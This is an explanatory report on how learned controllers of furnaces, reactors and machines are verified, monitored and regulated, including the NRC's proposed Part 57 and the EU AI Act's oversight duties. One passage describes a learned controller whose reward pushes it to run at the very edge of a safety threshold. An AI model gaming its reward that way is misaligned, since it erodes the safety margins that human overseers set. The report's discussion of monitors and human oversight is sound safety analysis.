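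The tools can be wrong. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Over two months, the AI model Claude wrote most of the tool that came second in 2026. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, and this rounding can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

A proof about the network alone doesn't show that the plant stays safe, because each command changes the next reading. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a separate competition that tests the controller together with a model of the plant. One of the four tools, CORA, proved that a simulated drone would settle at its target height within five seconds. The drone's network had three layers of 64 neurons and roughly 9,000 weights. CORA could not determine whether a spacecraft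 controlled by a network with about 67,000 weights would stay within a speed limit for 40 seconds while docking. The spacecraft looked stable in simulations, but the range of states that CORA calculated kept growing until it was useless. The DIII-D network is between these two in size but has many more inputs.

Developers can make a controller easier to verify by training it with verification in mind. CORA took nearly seven minutes to verify an ordinarily trained robot-navigation controller, but about two seconds to verify one whose training had allowed for uncertainty about the robot's state.

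Even a successful proof covers only the model of the plant and the property that engineers wrote down. In the 275-parameter test, a small neural network trained to imitate a drone takes the drone's place, so a proof would hold only for the imitation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists network size and the limited range of properties that engineers can express among the field's open problems. No tool can prove that a burner never lights with somebody inside the furnace if none of the network's inputs detects people. Engineers also have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network. The monitor is usually much easier to verify, because a rule such as "switch at 317 °C" involves one reading and one comparison.

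### A reactor design that separates ranking from deciding

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of authority for microreactors, which are small enough to transport and might run at sites with no crew and an unreliable communication link. A remote supervisor could intervene but would not approve each action. The researchers work for MSBAI, the company developing the system.

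The design has three layers. A learned layer proposes and ranks actions, such as rotating the control drums, which are cylinders around the core that raise or lower its power. A grounding layer compares the learned layer's predictions with the reactor's actual state and demotes a proposal if the error is too large. A third layer uses a simplified physics model with known error bounds to check the action against limits on quantities such as fuel temperature. It would simulate about 100 variations of the action before any command reached a drum. If the action would break a limit, this layer vetoes it, conventional protection takes over and the supervisor receives an alert.

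The veto doesn't depend on how highly the learned layer ranks an action. This is safer than scoring a controller on output minus a penalty for exceeding a limit, because a large enough gain in output could outweigh the penalty.

Nobody has tested the complete design on a reactor. Grosvenor and colleagues say they have designed the check on reactor commands, and they describe the physics veto as a research target. They have built a simulated controller for the drums and a detector that responds to faults inserted into reactor data. Their strongest measured results come from aircraft simulations and satellite tracking, which are poor evidence that the veto would catch a dangerous drum movement.

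The deciding layer would also be a model, though one based on physics instead of training. The simulated controller, for example, relies on curves fitted to other simulations and represents the core with a single temperature. If 100 randomly chosen variations all stay within the limits, the chance of a violation could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The argument for safety would therefore have to depend mostly on the certified error bounds, and the main difficulty is producing them for a real reactor.

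### Permissives as a substitute for consent

These ideas are easiest to apply at a start, because the backup is to leave the equipment off. Suppose engineers wire a burner's fuel valve so that current reaches it only through contacts that close when the air is flowing, the gas pressure is right and the purge is complete. A learned controller, a tired operator or an intruder on the network can then request a start at any time, but none of them can open the valve early, because their requests cannot close the contacts.

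There is a good case that hardware permissives make human consent redundant. Automatic recycling boilers already start without it. Permissives also apply the same test to the thousandth request as to the first, which human reviewers generally don't.

Weighing the harm that approval prevents against the harm of needless refusals supports the same conclusion for many starts. Suppose only one in 10,000 requests that pass the permissives is unsafe. The unsafe requests look normal on the instruments, so a reviewer might stop 10% of them instead of 70%. Requiring the reviewer's approval would then be worthwhile only if an unsafe start did about 5,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal, instead of 700 times. A furnace explosion could do more harm than that, but most unsafe starts of pumps and fans would not.

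Permissives establish only that a start is safe under the conditions they measure, not that anybody wants it. A quarry's explosive charge may meet every technical condition for firing while the manager still intends to wait an hour. The Goldsboro switch protected against this kind of unintended start, and a permissive on the bomb's condition could not have replaced it.

### What an envelope can miss

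The envelope may be based on a wrong model. If the vessel's temperature can actually rise by 3 °C a second, it could reach 365 °C despite switching at 317 °C. If the model's rate is right but deposits in the pipes have slowed the cooling from 15 seconds to 25, the temperature could reach 370 °C.

A learned controller can make such errors more dangerous. If the controller earns more reward for running hotter and loses reward for switching to the backup, training pushes it to hold the vessel just below 317 °C, so it would be at the threshold every day. A conventional controller set to 290 °C might come near the threshold once a year, so a mistake in the envelope could stay harmless for a long time.

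A controller and its monitor can fail together if they share a sensor. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot near London. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the displayed level stayed constant as a pipeline filled the tank. The alarms did not sound because they used the same gauge. A separate switch should have cut off the flow, but it failed because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. Nobody had fitted the padlock because the site's staff did not know what it was for. The petrol vapour exploded and injured 43 people.

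The separate switch gave the tank the kind of diversity that *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also recommends for learned systems, but only a realistic test would have shown that the switch was disabled.

Engineers overlook some hazards, and others are hard to detect with a sensor. Industry protects technicians inside a machine without using a sensor. Before climbing in, each worker switches off the power supply and locks the switch with a personal padlock. Nobody can restore the power until every worker has removed their own lock. With these locks, the hardware permissive is the consent of the people whom the start would hurt. A supervisor's approval from a distant control room can't replace that consent.

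Some processes have no backup that can recover them once they start. Engineers can sometimes divide such a start into a part they can reverse and a part they can't, with a permissive between them, a condition that must be met before the second part can begin. The Space Shuttle's main engines lit about six seconds before lift-off, and the computers checked them before lighting the solid-fuel boosters, which nobody could shut down. Five times between 1984 and 1994, the computers stopped a launch after the main engines had begun to light. A person could hardly have made that check in the time available, but once the boosters were burning, safety depended on what people had found and decided beforehand.

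### Approving the envelope

The evening before Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold could stiffen the rubber seals in the joints. They advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), and the forecast was far colder. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent new launch criteria. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The next morning the main engines passed their automatic checks and the boosters lit. A seal failed, and all seven people aboard died.

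Human consent was the last protection against this hazard, and it failed even though the right information had reached people with the power to refuse. Mulloy had a point about the timing. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and could have set a temperature limit months before, without the pressure of an imminent launch. A limit in the launch rules would also have required anyone who wanted to launch despite it to justify doing so.

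If permissives and monitors take over the individual decisions, human authority matters most in this earlier decision. Somebody has to approve the 350 °C limit, the 2 °C a second, the 15 seconds and the 3 °C, and know how engineers measured each one. The rate of 2 °C a second is sound if they measured it with the heater at full power. If an engineer instead used the fastest rise in last year's records, 1.2 °C a second, the threshold would be 329 °C. But the 1.2 °C a second reflects how the old controller ran the heater, and a retrained controller that uses full power could take the vessel to 362 °C.

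Changes to the envelope deserve as much care as the original, because they tend to loosen it. Every switch to the backup reduces production, so managers will ask whether the limit could be raised to 325 °C. Approving this seemingly modest increase of 8 °C means accepting that the vessel could reach 358 °C, and a change form that shows that temperature would make the decision clearer. Temporary bypasses are changes too, and need an expiry time. The learned controller should not be able to alter any of these settings, which engineers can ensure by putting them behind a physical key.

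People are better suited to approving an envelope than to approving a thousand starts, because they do it rarely, have weeks to review it, and can run tests or ask a second team to repeat the calculation with its own data. But a mistake in approving the envelope affects every start until somebody notices it, whereas a mistaken approval at the control desk affects only one. This is a reason to keep requiring a person's consent for starts that no backup can reverse, and for the first few starts after any change to the envelope.

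## What regulators now require of people and machines

Safety rules seldom explicitly require a person to give the start command. More often they specify who may use the controls, when equipment may start by itself, or how a person can stop it. American reactor rules show these differences most clearly, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is rewriting them and has had to consider how much of an operator's job a machine can take over.

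### A licensed person at the controls

Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which covers today's American power reactors, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls. The controls are the equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. Staff may use other equipment that could affect the power only with that operator's knowledge and consent.

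Part 50 plants also may not practise load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. A grid dispatcher can phone the control room and ask for less power, but the dispatcher's computer can't move the controls. The rule is presumably meant to prevent someone without a licence from operating the reactor remotely.

Part 53, a newer and optional framework for all reactor types, permits load following with safeguards. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Both frameworks could still change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July the NRC proposed 553 pages of amendments that would affect both.

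### Plants that don't depend on an operator

The largest change for operators would come from Part 57, which the NRC proposed on 1 May 2026 for microreactors and other reactors of similarly low risk. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a reactor qualifies only if it contains no more than 10 metric tons of fuel and an accident would expose no one at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, which is somewhat more than the average American receives in a year from all sources.

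The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a rule, Part 57, that would divide plants into two classes. At an operator-dependent plant, people have to act to keep the radiation dose from an accident within the 1 rem limit, so the NRC would license each operator individually, much as it does now. At an operator-independent plant, the design keeps the dose within that limit even if nobody acts.

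Operators at the second kind of plant would hold a general licence, which takes effect without an application to the NRC. Their employer would train and examine them and send the NRC a list of their names once a year. The NRC would approve the examination programme but not the training programme, and would not require a medical examination.

The NRC would also allow autonomous operation and remote operation, which it defines as controlling the reactor from outside the site boundary. It evidently expects some sites to have nobody on them, because it proposes that their owners check their stock of more highly enriched fuel at least every six months.

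People would keep some powers at every Part 57 plant, most importantly the ability to begin a manual shutdown immediately. Operators would also need displays that let them judge the plant's condition, and some of these requirements date back to Three Mile Island. In an emergency, a generally licensed operator could authorise a departure from the plant's licence to protect the public. The NRC would allow this because it can't predict every situation a plant might meet. That is also a good reason not to leave such decisions to a controller trained on predicted situations.

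These provisions come from the proposed rule. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to issue the final rule by 23 November 2026. On that day the agency published two notices about other matters, one giving guidance on reactor designs that other government departments had already authorised and the other concerning a fuel facility in Tennessee, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). It is unclear whether the NRC met the deadline for Part 57 or changed the rule's provisions on operators.

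### Who would start a Part 57 reactor

The proposal is fairly clear about the first start. A manufacturer could load fuel at the factory and ship the reactor with features that prevent criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The operating licence would suspend permission to run the reactor while those features were in place. The owner couldn't begin removing them from a fuelled reactor before meeting all the licence conditions. This works like a permissive, but it depends on legal conditions instead of a switch and applies only until the features are removed.

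Sections 57.60 and 57.390 to 57.429 cover the technical content of applications and the rules for operators. In explaining them, the NRC does not say who would order a reactor's later starts, such as a restart after maintenance or a trip. Applicants would have to submit a staffing plan and describe their plans for initial and normal operations and any design features for remote or autonomous operation. The proposal mentions notifying the NRC when start-up testing is complete, but the purpose is to help the agency calculate annual fees.

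The NRC could still require a human command in an individual licence. It might write that requirement into the technical specifications, the binding limits on how a plant operates, or rely on the staffing plan, which an owner couldn't change without the NRC's approval. But the requirement would then depend on what each applicant proposed and how firmly the reviewers pressed for it.

The provision on load following is also ambiguous about startup. Part 57 would define load following as a plant "automatically changing its output to match expected demand" when it receives outside instructions or signals. The plant would need a safeguard, which could be an automated control system, automatic protection, or a qualified person who watches continuously and can intervene at once. The definition does not clearly exclude starting from zero output. If it covers that case, a customer's rising demand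 could start a reactor, much as falling steam pressure starts an automatic recycling boiler. The NRC probably had a running plant in mind, and a few more words in the rule would resolve the ambiguity.

### Does a controller manipulate the controls?

The Atomic Energy Act, which gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its powers, requires the Commission to license operators. It defines an operator as any individual who manipulates the controls of a nuclear facility. A computer is not an individual, so the Act doesn't require a licence for it, but this doesn't settle whether a computer may do an operator's work.

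Under proposed section 57.399, only licensed operators could operate a plant's controls, with exceptions for training. This is most sensibly read as a limit on which people may use the controls, with an autonomous controller counting as equipment that the NRC reviews along with the pumps and valves. A literal reading would forbid the controller from moving a control rod, which the NRC can't have meant, since it invites applications for autonomous operation. The more sensible reading also fits existing practice. Many pressurised-water reactors move some of their control rods automatically to hold the coolant at the right temperature, and nobody licenses that equipment as an operator.

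A person needs training, an examination and a licence to withdraw a control rod, but a learned controller could withdraw one because it is part of an approved design. Relying on design approval is reasonable for a temperature control whose response engineers can calculate. For a learned controller, the approval would rest mostly on tests of one particular network, so it matters what happens when the owner retrains it.

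Part 57 would rely on an existing NRC procedure for deciding which changes a plant can make without the agency's approval. That procedure depends on the phrase "important to safety", which Part 57 doesn't use, and the NRC has asked the public whether it should explain how to apply the procedure or write a separate one. An owner who regarded retraining a controller as a minor software update might not ask for approval. The final rule or its guidance could prevent this by stating that a retrained controller counts as a new one.

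It is also unclear whether someone who instructs the controller is an operator. Suppose a manager in another city tells an autonomous controller to bring a reactor to full power. She hasn't touched a control, but the reactor starts because of her. The proposal offers some support for requiring her to hold a licence, because it creates a category of unlicensed "auxiliary operators" who may work on parts of the plant but may neither manipulate the controls nor direct anyone else to do so. The manager needs a licence if instructing a computer counts as directing the manipulation of controls. Otherwise, authority to start the reactor could pass to anyone with access to the scheduling software.

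The NRC calls remote and autonomous operation "a paradigm shift for the nuclear industry and the NRC". In the proposal, it asked whether to allow them at plants where an accident would have low consequences, and what further requirements should apply. The experiment at Purdue's PUR-1 reactor doesn't answer these questions, because the controller there only adjusted the power of a reactor that was already running.

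### A plant that needs no help can still receive a bad command

The test for an operator-independent plant is demanding and useful, but it covers only failures to act. Operators can also cause damage by acting, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut the flow of cooling water. A controller could likewise cause damage by withdrawing too many control rods during startup.

The NRC deals with harmful actions elsewhere in the proposal. For example, it would let owners write their own rules on alcohol, drugs and fatigue if either their plant needs no operator action to stay within the dose limit or no credible error by an operator or maintenance worker could push the dose above it. The NRC also asked the public how to determine whether an error is credible.

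According to the National Law Review, an applicant could show that its reactor meets the 1 rem limit by analysing either of two types of accident. A maximum hypothetical accident is deliberately pessimistic and meant to be worse than anything that could happen. A maximum credible accident leaves out assumptions that are physically unrealistic or excessively cautious.

If the hypothetical accident is worse than anything the controller could cause, nobody needs to understand the controller to trust the limit. If the analysis uses a credible accident instead, someone has to decide which of the controller's commands to include. Decades of records help engineers judge which mistakes people make, but a new neural network has no such record. It is safer to assume the worst command the hardware can carry out, as a runtime monitor on a heated vessel should assume full power. An applicant could then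 make its case easier by limiting how far or how fast the rods can move.

### Starting a machine in Europe

The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires that machines sold in the EU start only by "voluntary actuation of a control device provided for the purpose". The same rule applies to restarting after any stop and to significant changes in how a machine is running. The word "voluntary" excludes starts caused by a falling tool, a returning power supply or somebody leaning on the panel. The Directive doesn't apply to nuclear equipment whose failure could release radioactivity, so it overlaps very little with the NRC's rules.

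As an exception, machines in automatic mode may start, restart or change their operating conditions without anyone's intervention, provided that this doesn't create a hazardous situation. On a packaging line, for example, a person typically turns on automatic mode in the morning. A conveyor may then start whenever a sensor detects a box, perhaps a thousand times before evening.

The exception lets manufacturers rely on permissives instead of consent. A manufacturer can let a learned controller choose when to start a robot, as long as the robot is behind a fence and an interlock keeps it still while the gate is open. Without the fence, the manufacturer would have to show that the robot is harmless whenever it starts, which is difficult if nobody can predict when the controller will start it.

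The Directive also protects people whom the operator can't see. An operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning, and anyone in danger must have time to leave or prevent the start. This lets the person at risk veto the start. She has a better view of the danger than a distant supervisor and a stronger reason to act, but she still has to hear the warning and be able to move.

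A new Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the rule on starting and the exception for automatic mode, and adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The control system of such a machine must not make it act beyond its defined task and intended space of movement. It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment, and neither the operators nor the machine's own learning may change them in a way that could create a hazard.

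These requirements resemble the engineered envelopes that runtime assurance depends on. The Regulation also applies a stricter rule than most machinery faces to systems that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to perform a safety function: an independent body must assess them before they go on sale. A learned system that detects people near a press would need this assessment, but one that only sets the press's speed would not need it on that ground.

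The term "self-evolving" is poorly chosen. It clearly covers a controller that keeps learning in the factory, but it may not cover a network that engineers train in a simulator and then freeze, as they did for the DIII-D fusion machine. Such a network can be just as hard to interpret, even though it doesn't evolve once installed. A manufacturer could argue that its frozen controller is ordinary software, and the requirements would then not apply to many of the controllers for which they seem most useful.

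Under separate provisions, mobile machines that drive themselves, such as some farm vehicles, must have a supervisory function that lets a person stop or start them remotely, or send them to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate if this function isn't working. Before using these commands, the supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras. Part 57 would require displays for reactor operators, but the NRC doesn't link them to a start command.

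### The AI Act and the ability to intervene

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

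Nothing in this list requires a person to approve a start, such as an AI system opening a gas valve. The drafters knew how to require approval, because Article 14 does so, but only for systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical feature. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

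Still, an authority could read "effectively" as requiring human approval before some processes start. If a process can do its damage faster than a supervisor can respond, she can oversee it effectively only by deciding beforehand whether it starts. The Act supports this reading by requiring measures that match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. But a provider could also meet the requirement with a monitor that stops the process automatically, and no court has yet had to choose between these interpretations.

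Article 14's provision on automation bias is weak. It asks that people stay aware of the tendency, whereas the experiments with radiologists and office volunteers suggest that reviewers instead need independent information and a way to refuse that puts little burden on them. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many unsafe requests those people catch.

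The Act covers AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. A learned controller that starts pumps at a gasworks meets the second condition. But the Act's explanatory text describes the safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A gasworks can't function without its pump controller, so on this narrower reading Article 14 would apply to a learned alarm but not to the learned controller that triggers it.

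The broader reading is better because the controller can do more harm than the alarm. The explanatory text is not binding, but companies and courts use it to interpret the binding text, so official guidance is needed on which reading applies.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

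The Omnibus also affects machinery. Under the compromise that negotiators described in May 2026, the AI Act would no longer apply directly to AI in machines covered by the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission could add equivalent requirements under that Regulation instead. Manufacturers would avoid two overlapping assessments, but Article 14's protections would apply to a learned controller in a factory only to the extent that the Commission adds them to the Machinery Regulation.

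### Start, stop or intervene

The regimes protect different powers, as the table shows.

| Regime | Starting | Stopping | Intervening during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 50 | Only licensed people may manipulate the controls | Automatic trip and manual shutdown | A licensed operator stays at the controls |
| Part 53 | Output may follow outside signals, with safeguards | Automatic protection and people | Depends on how far safety relies on operators |
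| Proposed Part 57 | No stated rule on who orders a restart | A person must be able to begin a shutdown immediately | Possible from outside the site |
| Machinery rules | A voluntary human act, unless an automatic start is harmless | The stop control overrides the start control | From 2027, self-evolving machines must remain correctable |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No general rule | A stop button or similar, leading to a safe state | People can disregard, override or reverse the output |

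All five protect the stop command in some form, which makes sense because stopping usually removes a hazard. Only the machinery rules state a general rule about starting, and their exception to it depends on whether an automatic start would be hazardous, not on how sophisticated the controller is. The NRC could adapt this rule for Part 57 by requiring a licensed person to command each restart unless the applicant shows that an automatic restart would be safe under any command the controller can give.

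### The case for loosening, and the objections

In Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, supports Part 57 on economic grounds. He argues that America needs more electricity for data centres and industry, and that investors will go elsewhere if approvals are slow or unpredictable, because "Regulatory uncertainty is capital risk". The NRC thinks it could issue an operating licence within six to twelve months of accepting a complete application, if construction and any hearings also go quickly.

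The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the rule would save industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. The estimate assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, so the savings are about $1.7 million to $5.3 million per applicant. The NRC attributes the savings to fewer requests for exemptions from rules written for large reactors, so the estimate is of very little use for judging the value of letting a controller start a reactor.

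Most of the saving from autonomy would come from not paying people to sit beside a reactor that is running steadily. Requiring a person to command each start would preserve nearly all of that saving. If a microreactor starts six times a year and a licensed person spends four hours on each start, the work takes 24 hours a year. Reviewers of cooling pumps or software agents face far more than six requests a year.

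Requiring a human to start the process can have other drawbacks, though. Suppose a microreactor heats a remote Arctic village and shuts down automatically in January, while a storm has cut the satellite link. If only a distant operator can restart it, the village may lose its heat for days, so failing to start the reactor can be dangerous too. An automatic restart might be justified there, but so might a backup boiler or a licensed resident who can give the command on site.

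The safety argument for loosening the requirements is that these reactors can do less harm. Jeremy Bowen, who heads the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's office for advanced reactors, told reporters that their risks are closer to those of research reactors than of large power stations. If the design prevents a serious release without anyone's help, an operator adds little protection and may make mistakes. The argument depends on the dose limit being right for each design, since the NRC's *Proposed Part 57* also lists as features of the rule reactors within population centres and the end of full-time resident inspectors.

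One objection is that the remaining operators may lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned. The NRC expects that some generally licensed operators may go very long periods without having to move the controls by hand. They would keep their licences as long as their jobs could someday require it. Owners would need a programme to keep them proficient, but the NRC would not require a full simulator. An operator responsible for several remote plants would also face the queues that weaken a veto.

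A more serious objection is that if nobody approves individual starts, safety depends more on the NRC reviewers who approve the design, its limits and its controller. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency is losing staff at an unusual rate and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". The Vanguard USA reports that in November the NRC narrowed the role of its independent committee on reactor safety, which under the proposal would examine the novel parts of each Part 57 application.

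The NRC forecasts an average of 56 applicants a year. At six to twelve months each, between 28 and 56 reviews would be under way at once. Many would be for copies of approved designs, which are much quicker to check, but a flaw in an approved controller would reach every reactor that uses it.

A related rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 raised similar worries. It lets companies reuse safety data from reactors tested by the Departments of Energy and Defense. According to FedScoop, critics including the Union of Concerned Scientists feared that the NRC would rely on other agencies' judgements or accept lower standards. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently, and it revised the rule to say that its safety standards had not changed. It can only keep that assurance if it has enough staff to carry it out.

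The main argument for delay in Europe was that the technical standards companies need to comply with the AI Act were not ready. A waterworks can't easily prove that its controller meets Article 14 if nobody has agreed how to test a stop button or an operator's understanding. But owners can install learned controllers before the standards are ready. The joint guidance on operational technology, which isn't binding, advises them to keep a person in the loop in the meantime. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when its duties begin, until somebody significantly changes their design. A private company that installs a learned controller at a waterworks in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 14.
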